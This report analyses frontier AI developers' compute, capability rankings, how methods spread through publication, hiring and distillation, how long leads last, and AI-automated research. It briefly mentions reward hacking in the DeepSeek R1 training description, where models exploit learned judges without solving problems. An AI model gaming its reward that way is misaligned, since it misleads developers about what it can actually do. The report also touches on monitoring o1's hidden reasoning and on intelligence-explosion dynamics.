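| Anthropic | 209 (145 to 298) | 1,190 (842 to 1,717) | 49 |
| Meta | 248 (124 to 480) | 996 (606 to 1,638) | outside the top three |
| xAI | 203 (171 to 237) | 635 (587 to 787) | outside the top three |

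These totals cover research, training and serving customers. OpenAI's total is the most reliable, because the company disclosed its electrical capacity and Epoch AI only had to work out which chips that power ran. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess what share of a much larger fleet goes to frontier AI. Meta may use anywhere from a third to four fifths of its operating chips for frontier AI, and it uses the rest mainly to recommend posts and advertisements.

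Anthropic's figure relies on a competitor's estimate. OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in a memo arguing to investors that OpenAI was ahead in compute. The memo gave OpenAI's own capacity as 1.9 gigawatts, according to Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?*. Reported spending suggests a wider gap, since Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42% of OpenAI's total.

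Part of the difference may come from timing. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for 2025 were $7.33 billion, according to its draft prospectus, as reported in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Only $2.33 billion of that came in the first half of the year, leaving about $5 billion for the second. Anthropic's compute may therefore have been larger relative to OpenAI's in December than over the year as a whole. Anthropic also uses many Amazon and Google chips, which are probably cheaper than Nvidia's.

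Peak arithmetic is also an imperfect measure. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) describes an Epoch AI model in which Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of its older H200 for running AI agents, a much larger gap than in peak arithmetic. When Epoch AI tested this on Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half of its predicted speed. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips, while about half of Anthropic's capacity in late 2025 was in Amazon's Trainium2. OpenAI's advantage in serving customers and in generating attempts for reinforcement learning could therefore be larger than the table shows.

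### Anthropic near the top and Meta behind

Anthropic had the third-most compute at the end of 2025, yet its best model was within one point of OpenAI's. OpenAI had only about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. At 0.79 log-odds per factor of ten in compute, that would raise a score of 50% to 53%. If the spending figures are a better guide and OpenAI had 2.4 times as much, the score would rise to 57%. Anthropic could have made up either difference with an efficiency gain smaller than the typical fourfold difference between two models from one developer. Its model's performance is evidence of competent research, but a large secret advantage isn't needed to explain it.

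Meta's position is harder to explain by compute. The central estimate of its compute is only 16% below Anthropic's, and if the errors in the two estimates are independent, there is roughly a one in three chance that Meta had more. Even if Meta gave frontier AI only a third of its operating chips, it would have had more than half as much compute as Anthropic.

A fairer comparison uses earlier compute, because developers train a model months before releasing it. At the end of 2024, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each had between 200,000 and 250,000 H100-equivalents, by central estimates. A year later, only Anthropic had a model among the top three. It had also acquired almost twice as much compute as xAI, partly because customers wanted its models. Since better models can help a developer get more compute, the correlation between compute rank and capability rank overstates how much compute contributes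 to success.

The top positions also change too often for the order of the top three to mean much. OpenAI's o1 led Epoch AI's capabilities index at the end of 2024 with 142.7. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in March 2025 with 144.6, although their 90% intervals overlapped. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, according to ProPakistani. It was Anthropic's first lead on the index in two years.

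### Whether private data is an advantage

Developers' private data includes licensed text, tasks that experts have written for reinforcement learning, and records of how people use their products. In a small experiment, Patel and Han found that better public data had improved efficiency more than better public recipes. If private data is similarly valuable, it could account for much of what looks like a developer's superior technique.

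Data seems to be most useful when it closely matches the work a model will do. A company with a popular coding tool can see which tasks its model fails at and build training tasks like them. It can't always train on users' work directly. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both promise business customers that they won't do so by default. Owning a lot of data is clearly not enough, since Meta has the posts and videos of billions of users and still trailed.

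Bob McGrew thinks even proprietary data will lose value as AI improves (*OpenAI's former Head of Research, Bob McGrew*). That seems most likely where a computer can check the answers, because a model can then produce its own training data. It seems less likely for knowledge that a company gains only by operating for years, such as which repairs to a machine lasted.

### Telling the explanations apart

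Anthropic's success and Meta's failure could have several causes, and each should leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Lower loss than a rival's with equal training compute and the same data |
| Better data | An advantage that disappears when the rival trains on the same data |
| Focus on coding | High scores in coding and agent work, but ordinary ones elsewhere |
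| Better execution | Fewer failed runs, and a change in results when managers or staff change |
| Different allocation of compute | Equal results once the comparison covers only research compute |

Anthropic's focus on coding is the explanation with the best public evidence. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second pattern in benchmark scores besides general ability, though its statistical significance was borderline. The pattern describes models that are good at agent tasks but weak at vision and mathematics, and Epoch named it after Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 also beat GPT-5.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, although GPT-5.2 led overall, according to VentureBeat. The Artificial Analysis index gave half its weight to coding and agents, so Anthropic's specialisation helped its rank. An index with more mathematics and vision would probably have ranked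 Anthropic lower.

How developers divide their compute may explain some of the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, which leaves about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. Anthropic used more than half of its compute for research and training. If the share was 60%, Anthropic had about 710,000 H100-equivalents for this work, or 82% of OpenAI's research compute, while its total compute was 68% of OpenAI's. Audited figures from both companies, using the same definition of research, would settle the comparison.

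Execution is the most popular explanation for Meta's position. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) blames dysfunction and turnover among Meta's leaders, and some facts fit. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for Llama 4, but the largest run it disclosed used 32,000, and it never released the resulting model, Behemoth. Meta later hired researchers from its rivals and spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. By October 2026, Meta was comparing its new model with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

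Meta's recovery suggests that people matter, but it doesn't show why. The new staff may have managed projects better or brought algorithms with them. Meta also bought more compute during the same period and gained closer access to a data supplier. Departures offer a somewhat better test, because researchers can remember an idea but can't legally take a dataset. If rivals usually catch up soon after hiring a leader's researchers, with little change in their own data or compute, the leader's main advantage is probably know-how.

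Outsiders could separate the effects of algorithms and data by repeating Patel and Han's experiment with two developers' private recipes and datasets. If one developer's recipe did better with both datasets, that developer would have better algorithms, and if both recipes did better with one developer's dataset, that developer would have better data. The independent evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit could run Anthropic's part of the experiment, but a rival would have to give them the same access. The runs would also need to be large enough to show the benefits of techniques that help only at scale.

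## How breakthroughs spread and how long a lead lasts

A better method gives its discoverer an advantage until rivals learn it, find another one, or make up the difference with more compute. Knowledge that rivals use without funding its discovery is called a spillover. Some spillovers convey only a general idea, while others convey detailed know-how. Distillation passes on a model's abilities without revealing the method behind them.

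### Routes to a rival

Publication transfers the most information between developers. Once DeepSeek had published multi-head latent attention and GRPO, any developer could read the equations and try them. Rivals still need time to test a method and train a model with it. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need a new training run, which might take three months. Developers can keep methods from spreading this way by publishing less. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report gave test scores but withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety.

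Researchers who change employers take unpublished know-how with them, including which ideas failed. Most research compute goes into experiments, so a new employer can save a lot of compute by skipping the ones that a recruit has already seen fail. The transfer can start within days, though one person seldom knows a whole recipe. California, where most of the leading US developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor, so companies rely on trade-secret law. In September 2025, for example, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain xAI's trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. A lawsuit can deter people from copying files, but they still remember what they learned, and the case may well last longer than the technical lead in dispute.

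A product shows rivals that something is possible and may contain clues to how it works. For instance, Epoch AI's timings of long prompts gave a clue to Claude Sonnet 5's attention design but weren't enough to identify it. Rivals can collect such clues within hours of a release, but working out which explanation is right takes much longer.

Rivals can also distill a model as soon as they can use it, without knowing how its developer built it. The developer can ban suspicious accounts, hide part of the output, or restrict who may use the model.

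Developers can make the same discovery without learning it from each other, because researchers who read the same papers and use similar chips often have similar ideas. This happens faster once someone has shown that an idea works, because managers will then put more people and compute behind it. A rival that lacks a good base model or the right software may still be unable to use the idea.

Spillovers also benefit the leaders, who can read their smaller rivals' papers and hire their staff. Epoch AI cites an economic study in which a 10% increase in research spending by technologically similar firms raised a company's market value by 2% to 3%. That result isn't directly comparable with a gap in compute, but Epoch AI doubts that such spillovers could make up for having a tenth as much compute.

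### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to a major algorithmic innovation rather than to much more training compute.

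Rivals got useful information from the announcement. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and more time spent on each answer. OpenAI also published a few full chains of thought as examples. It withheld the algorithm, the training problems and the amount of compute, and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

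DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the announcement. The release dates and most of the compute estimates below come from Epoch AI's database of models.

| Reasoning model | Developer | Release | Days after o1's announcement | Estimated training compute, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 4 × 10^25 for o1, a guess |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 4 × 10^24 |
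| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| QwQ-32B | Alibaba | 5 March 2025 | 174 | 3.5 × 10^24, speculative |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 194 | unknown |

The figure for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and added little compute. If that is right, R1 used about a tenth as much compute as o1. Moonshot presented its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, at about the same time as R1. A speaker on The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod* wondered whether Moonshot and DeepSeek were coordinating. A simpler explanation is that both had spent the autumn following the same clue.

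DeepSeek disclosed far more than OpenAI had. It released R1's weights, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method in enough detail for others to attempt it. The team first trained R1-Zero, the version without worked examples, by applying GRPO directly to the DeepSeek-V3 base model. A program checked each response and gave one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the reasoning in a marked section. The team avoided a neural network judge because models learn to exploit such judges without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese.

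To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples of reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an added reward for staying in one language. This slightly reduced performance.
3. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 samples of reasoning, added 200,000 samples of other kinds, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them.
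4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning for 1,700 steps. Rewards based on human preferences came in only for the last 400, because longer use led to reward hacking.

The first version of the DeepSeek R1 paper left out how many answers the model generated at each training step. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* therefore assumed 65,536, based on DeepSeek's earlier work, and estimated that the first round of reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or a fifth of the compute for pre-training. A later version gives 32 questions per step with 16 answers each, or 512 answers. Over 10,400 steps, the model would have generated 5.3 million answers, about a hundredth of the 524 million implied by Epoch AI's estimate. The answers may have been longer than Epoch AI assumed, but probably not by enough to make up the difference.

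The chip time supports the same conclusion. An online summary called *DeepSeek R1* lists 147,000 hours on H800 chips for all of R1's training after V3, worth $294,000 at $2 an hour, compared with about 2.7 million hours for pre-training V3. Any estimate of o1's compute that uses 6 × 10^23 FLOP as its baseline, as Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* suggests doing, could therefore be much too high.

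Adding reasoning to a strong base model was cheap, which helps explain why reasoning models spread so quickly. DeepSeek had also developed most of what it needed for R1 itself during 2024. It introduced GRPO and multi-head latent attention before o1 came out, and released V3, R1's base model, in December. A company that had to build these first would have needed much longer.

How closely R1 matched o1 depends on the test. On the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported both models' scores, o1 scored higher on six and R1 on five, but developers tend to choose benchmarks that suit their own models. On Epoch AI's broader index, even the improved R1 of May 2025 scored 142.0 to o1's 142.7, a difference well within the margin of error.

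### AlphaFold 2, with only an outline to go on

The reproduction of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 is a cleaner test of how much rivals can do with only a general idea. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. When DeepMind first showed its results in late 2020, it gave only an outline of the design. Outsiders knew that the system used attention, worked from sets of related protein sequences, and learned to predict the final structure directly. They didn't know the exact architecture, the quantity it minimised in training, or many of the training techniques.

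About seven months later, a small academic team published a similar system, RoseTTAFold. DeepMind's full paper appeared on the same day, so the team can't have used the details in it. Epoch AI read the two systems' scores from published charts, on an accuracy measure where 100% is perfect, and got 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold had reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but its average shortfall from a perfect score was about twice as large.

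DeepMind revealed more about AlphaFold 2's architecture than OpenAI did about o1's training, yet DeepSeek came closer to matching o1, and in less time, than outside researchers came to matching AlphaFold 2. One likely reason is that DeepSeek was well equipped and had already worked on the same problem. Another is that its central method was simple. An outline helps less when performance depends on many design choices, as it did with AlphaFold 2.

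### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation in the strict sense trains a small model on a stronger model's probabilities for every possible next token. Rivals usually see only the finished text, but training on that text can also work. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The results below include scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

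| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability on MATH, an easier set of mathematics problems, but less than half of it on the other two tests. A developer that looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate the benefit of distillation.

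The training set had 800,000 examples and about 4 billion tokens. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for o1's output, so 4 billion tokens of reasoning would have cost $240,000. Rivals couldn't buy o1's raw reasoning, because OpenAI hid it. Epoch AI thinks the small amount of data required explains why OpenAI might want to hide it.

In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude, and alleged that MiniMax alone had at least 10 million exchanges with the model. If each contained about 10,000 tokens, as the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, MiniMax would have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. At the current list price of Anthropic's most expensive model in the earlier table, those tokens would cost at most $4 million, about 3% of MiniMax's yearly spending on research compute. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully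 improve a model's post-training.

A competitor's accusation isn't proof, and a count of exchanges doesn't show what a company did with them. Outsiders have looked for independent evidence by comparing the words and phrases that models overuse. One analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's. Epoch AI doesn't know how much weight to give this method, and its author has also heard suggestions that Anthropic may have trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

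Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. Olmo 3, an open model, beat similar models after training on a sixth as much text, though distillation was only one part of its training. Distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts. To build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task, a developer probably still has to create training environments and run its own reinforcement learning.

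### What a secret is worth

Suppose a developer finds a method with a compute efficiency gain of k. Its rivals don't know the method, but their effective compute grows g times a year through more chips and other improvements. If they started level, they will reach the developer's present capability after T years, where g^T = k. Therefore

T = ln(k) / ln(g)

If rivals' training compute grows fivefold a year and their software improves threefold, g is 15. A threefold gain then gives a lead of about 5 months, and a tenfold gain gives about 10 months. Both growth rates are uncertain, especially for software, so the table shows a range.

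| Yearly growth in rivals' effective compute (g) | Twofold gain | Threefold gain | Tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, from software alone | 7.6 months | 12.0 months | 25.2 months |
| 6, from compute growing 3 times and software 2 | 4.6 months | 7.4 months | 15.4 months |
| 15, from compute growing 5 times and software 3 | 3.1 months | 4.9 months | 10.2 months |
| 40, from compute growing 4 times and software 10 | 2.3 months | 3.6 months | 7.5 months |

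The discoverer keeps improving too. If it improves as fast as its rivals, it stays k times ahead for as long as the secret lasts, and T is its lead in time. If the whole industry improves faster, T shrinks even if nobody leaks anything.

A leak can end the advantage sooner. If rivals learn the method after t years and need d years to put it into a model, they reach the discoverer's original level after T or t + d years, whichever is shorter. If g is 15 and a new training run takes three months, a developer that published a threefold gain immediately would still be ahead for three months. Perfect secrecy would add less than two months, extending the lead to 4.9. For a tenfold gain, it would add about seven months, so secrecy is worth much more for rare large advances than for ordinary ones.

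OpenAI's o1 fits this pattern. Epoch AI put the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on science and mathematics. With g at 15, that gain would have given OpenAI a lead of about 10 months if rivals had learned nothing. DeepSeek roughly matched o1 on several science and mathematics benchmarks a little over four months after its release, apparently with much less compute, so the idea had almost certainly spread or DeepSeek had found it independently.

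A developer can keep a steady lead even if all its secrets eventually leak. If it finds a twofold gain every three months and keeps each one secret for six months, it always has two gains that its rivals lack. Together they give it a fourfold advantage, or a lead of about 6 months if g is 15. If it stopped research, it would lose this lead within six months.

### Changes at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and their median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest of these leads were o1's, at 98 days, and o1-mini's, at 96.

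The median lead for a model is seven weeks. Companies' leads last longer because a company sometimes replaces its own model at the top. OpenAI led for 194 days in a row, first with o1-mini and then with o1, until Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro also held first place in succession.

Some changes of leader are too small to be meaningful, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the central estimate. GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 by only half a point, although each score has an uncertainty interval about 9 points wide. Counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several leads moderately. The calculation is also retrospective, because Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as it adds new benchmarks.

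### How far behind open-weight models are

Another way to measure lead time is to compare open-weight models with the frontier. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average of three months.

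This test favors open-weight models because it counts a model as having caught up if it wins at least 5% of resampled comparisons. When Epoch AI required a higher central score, the lag grew to six months. The average score gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

Specialised tests also suggest a longer lag. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about 7 months in understanding photos of furniture assembly. Developers may tune open-weight models more aggressively for public benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models* concludes from private tests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest.

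A model can match one released only a few months earlier and still be far behind the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a model only 3.4 months older, on the Artificial Analysis index. Both scored 51, but Claude Fable 5 already had 60.

These averages also combine very different cases. An open-weight model took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, but R1 came only four months after o1-preview. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have trailed the US frontier by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven months.

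The formula converts these lags back into gaps in effective compute. With g at 15, a four-month lag corresponds to a factor of 2.5 and a seven-month lag to a factor of about 5. Epoch AI describes many Chinese and open-weight developers as having around a tenth of the leaders' compute. If these figures are roughly right, followers make up part of their compute disadvantage, probably partly through spillovers and distillation. The comparison is crude, because total compute isn't the same as training compute and g could be much higher or lower.

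### Leads that release dates hide

Release dates show when customers got a model, but a developer may have had it for months. OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. It therefore already had o3 when DeepSeek released R1 in January and seemed to have caught up. The released version of o3 scored 4.5 points more than o1 on Epoch AI's index, or about four months of progress at the later pace, although it may have differed from the version OpenAI had in December. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's.

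The measured lag between o1 and R1 depends on which date is used for o1. R1 came 130 days after OpenAI announced o1's results but 46 days after OpenAI released the full model on 5 December. The lag between the two companies' research could be longer than either figure, because OpenAI had o1 for some time before announcing it.

Followers can also hide their progress. An Epoch AI writer heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, but Anthropic didn't release Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 165 days after the announcement. If the rumour is true, most of this delay came from turning a known method into a finished product.

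Developers can also give a model to chosen customers first. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software vulnerabilities before the model's public release. As more of the strongest models go only to selected users or stay inside the companies that built them, public rankings will probably understate the leaders' advantage.

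### Keeping rivals from learning

OpenAI gave three reasons for hiding o1's raw reasoning: user experience, competitive advantage, and its wish to monitor the model's thinking. For monitoring to work, OpenAI wanted to avoid training the reasoning to follow its policies or users' preferences, but it didn't want users to see the result. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training on the reasoning. He builds software with these models, and he objected to OpenAI hiding key details of how the model handled a complex prompt.

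Secrecy protects a company's lead only until another developer publishes an equivalent. Hiding o1's reasoning made the model harder to distil, but rivals could still generate reasoning of their own. R1-Zero learned from problems with checkable answers, so it needed no examples from o1. When DeepSeek released R1's weights and showed its reasoning openly, other developers gained a source of reasoning text that didn't depend on access to o1's.

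Restricted release gives stronger protection because rivals can't collect outputs from a model they can't use. But the developer gives up sales and learns less about where the model fails. A developer that publishes less may also lose researchers to employers that let them publish, since many want credit for their work.

### When it pays to reveal a result

Revealing a result brings credit but helps rivals with the next step. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms competing on a two-stage project. Neither knows whether the first stage is solvable, and working on it costs money. A firm that solves it can disclose the solution and collect a first prize, after which both firms race for a second. Or it can keep the solution secret and work on the second stage alone, but must then share the first prize if its rival finds the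 solution too.

In the model's only symmetric equilibrium, a firm discloses an early success, conceals a later one, and gives up if it has found nothing after long enough. The reason is what each firm infers from the other's silence. During the early period, when any success would be public, the belief that the first stage is solvable falls to

α × e^(−2Ht) / (α × e^(−2Ht) + 1 − α)

where α is the initial belief, H is each firm's success rate if the stage is solvable, and t is time. With an even chance at the start and a success rate of 1 a year, six months of silence lower the belief from 50% to 27%. A firm that succeeds when its rival is about to give up has good reason to stay silent, because the rival may then leave the whole field to it.

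Suppose the first prize is 40, the second is 60, and there is a 25% chance that the rival has secretly solved the first stage. Just before an unsuccessful rival would give up, disclosure is worth 40 × 0.875 + 30 = 65. Silence is worth 100 × 0.875 = 87.5, because an unsuccessful rival will leave and the firm will collect both prizes. Early on, an unsuccessful rival would stay for a long time and might find the solution itself, so the firm does better to disclose and take the first prize.

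Song and Zhao contrast this with a model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which a result becomes more valuable as it matures. Firms in that model hold a result back at first and reveal it once it is valuable enough. A developer that spends months turning a research result into a reliable product faces the same trade-off, since waiting improves the product but gives a rival time to release one first.

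AI developers can sell a model without explaining how they trained it, an option that Song and Zhao leave out. OpenAI did this with o1, getting much of the reward for being first while keeping the details secret. But the release also showed every rival that the problem was solvable, so OpenAI could no longer hope that they would give up. DeepSeek had less of a lead to protect, and several competitors were close to the same result. By publishing R1's method and weights, DeepSeek gained worldwide attention and gave up an advantage that would probably have lasted only a few months.

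## What AI-run research does to leads and research choices

Rivals usually learn or rediscover a secret method within months. A model that can do research is harder to copy, because its developer can use it without selling it or explaining how it works. If better models do better research, and that research yields better models, the first developer to build such a model might extend its lead. But all the leading developers are trying to automate research. If they succeed at about the same time, the whole field could speed up while their ranking stays the same.

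### The loop and its threshold

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge a developer's effective workforce, which then builds better systems. Older technologies had similar loops. Better computer chips, for example, run better tools for designing chips. Progress accelerates only if each advance adds enough research capacity to outweigh the extra difficulty of finding the next one.

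The return to research measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, when both are steady. With a return of 1, effort has to double for every doubling of efficiency. Economists calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying this return by the percentage rise in research effort that a 1% rise in efficiency causes. If the developer adds no staff or chips, progress speeds up when the product is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

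In the table, the return is 1, so each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before. The first doubling takes 12 months, and the numbers of people and chips stay fixed.

| Growth in research effort with each doubling of efficiency | Product | Months for the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.58 | 12, 16, 21, 28 |
| 2 times | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2.5 times | 1.32 | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1 |

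In the bottom row, the times shrink so quickly that they would never total more than 60 months, however many doublings followed. Something would run out long before then, but economists call this pattern an intelligence explosion. As *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out, the threshold isn't a particular level of intelligence, so a very capable system could be below it if good ideas had become scarce enough.

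Suppose a second developer follows the same path six months later. Six months covers half of the first doubling in every row, but it covers about a fifth of the fourth doubling in the top row and almost all of it in the bottom row. The follower stays six months behind, while the gap in efficiency shrinks if the product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. To lengthen the delay, the leader needs something the follower lacks, such as a better research model or more chips to run it on.

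### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out which side of the threshold AI is on. They split the product into three parts:

return to research × rise in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of efficiency

They took the return to be 1, because efficiency and research effort are both estimated to grow about threefold a year. They measured capability on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points, and assumed that doubling efficiency does the same. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

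The actual effect seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, which gives a product of about 0.56, close to the top row of the table. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger and could soon become self-sustaining.

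That conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort still grows threefold, the return is 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% a point, so the 9% would be enough. If efficiency only doubles each year, the required gain rises to about 24%. Research effort may also be growing faster than threefold, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Also in July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, called its calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the risks of frontier AI.

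### What developers measure about themselves

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes an index of research automation that Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did this work, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises.

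In August, Claude "led" about 26% of the work, meaning that it reached level 4, compared with under 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90%, and it did none of the work with full autonomy. An obvious problem is that Claude was rating Claude. The index also counts only work that crosses a threshold, so the rise could reflect many tasks moving from just below level 4 to just above it. Nor does the share of tasks Claude led measure its share of progress, since a few difficult decisions can matter more than hundreds of routine jobs.

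OpenAI, also relying on its own measurement, said the same month that it had built an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. According to a chart from OpenAI's report, shown by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents was about $600 in late August, up from almost nothing in February.

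None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for that speedup, which is met when capability improves twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two.

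### The outside assessment

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that METR considered this figure uncertain. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that new data, extra hiring or a breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think they could explain why it lasted so long.

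Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's overall range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, is also wider than the interval from the index alone. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* also cautions that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

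Anthropic's share-sale filing says that the company "may imminently meet" its twofold threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it already has. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She also calculates how much AI must be helping individual researchers:

1. Capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If the two have contributed equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for two to three times.
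2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must work about four to nine times as fast, the square of the speed-up in methods.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, but self-reports of this kind have a poor record. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI doubled the value of their work in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew of earlier gaps between perceived and actual gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for counting a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. Code output suggests a smaller gain. Anthropic's contributors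 merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, but some of his colleagues at METR dispute even this lower estimate.

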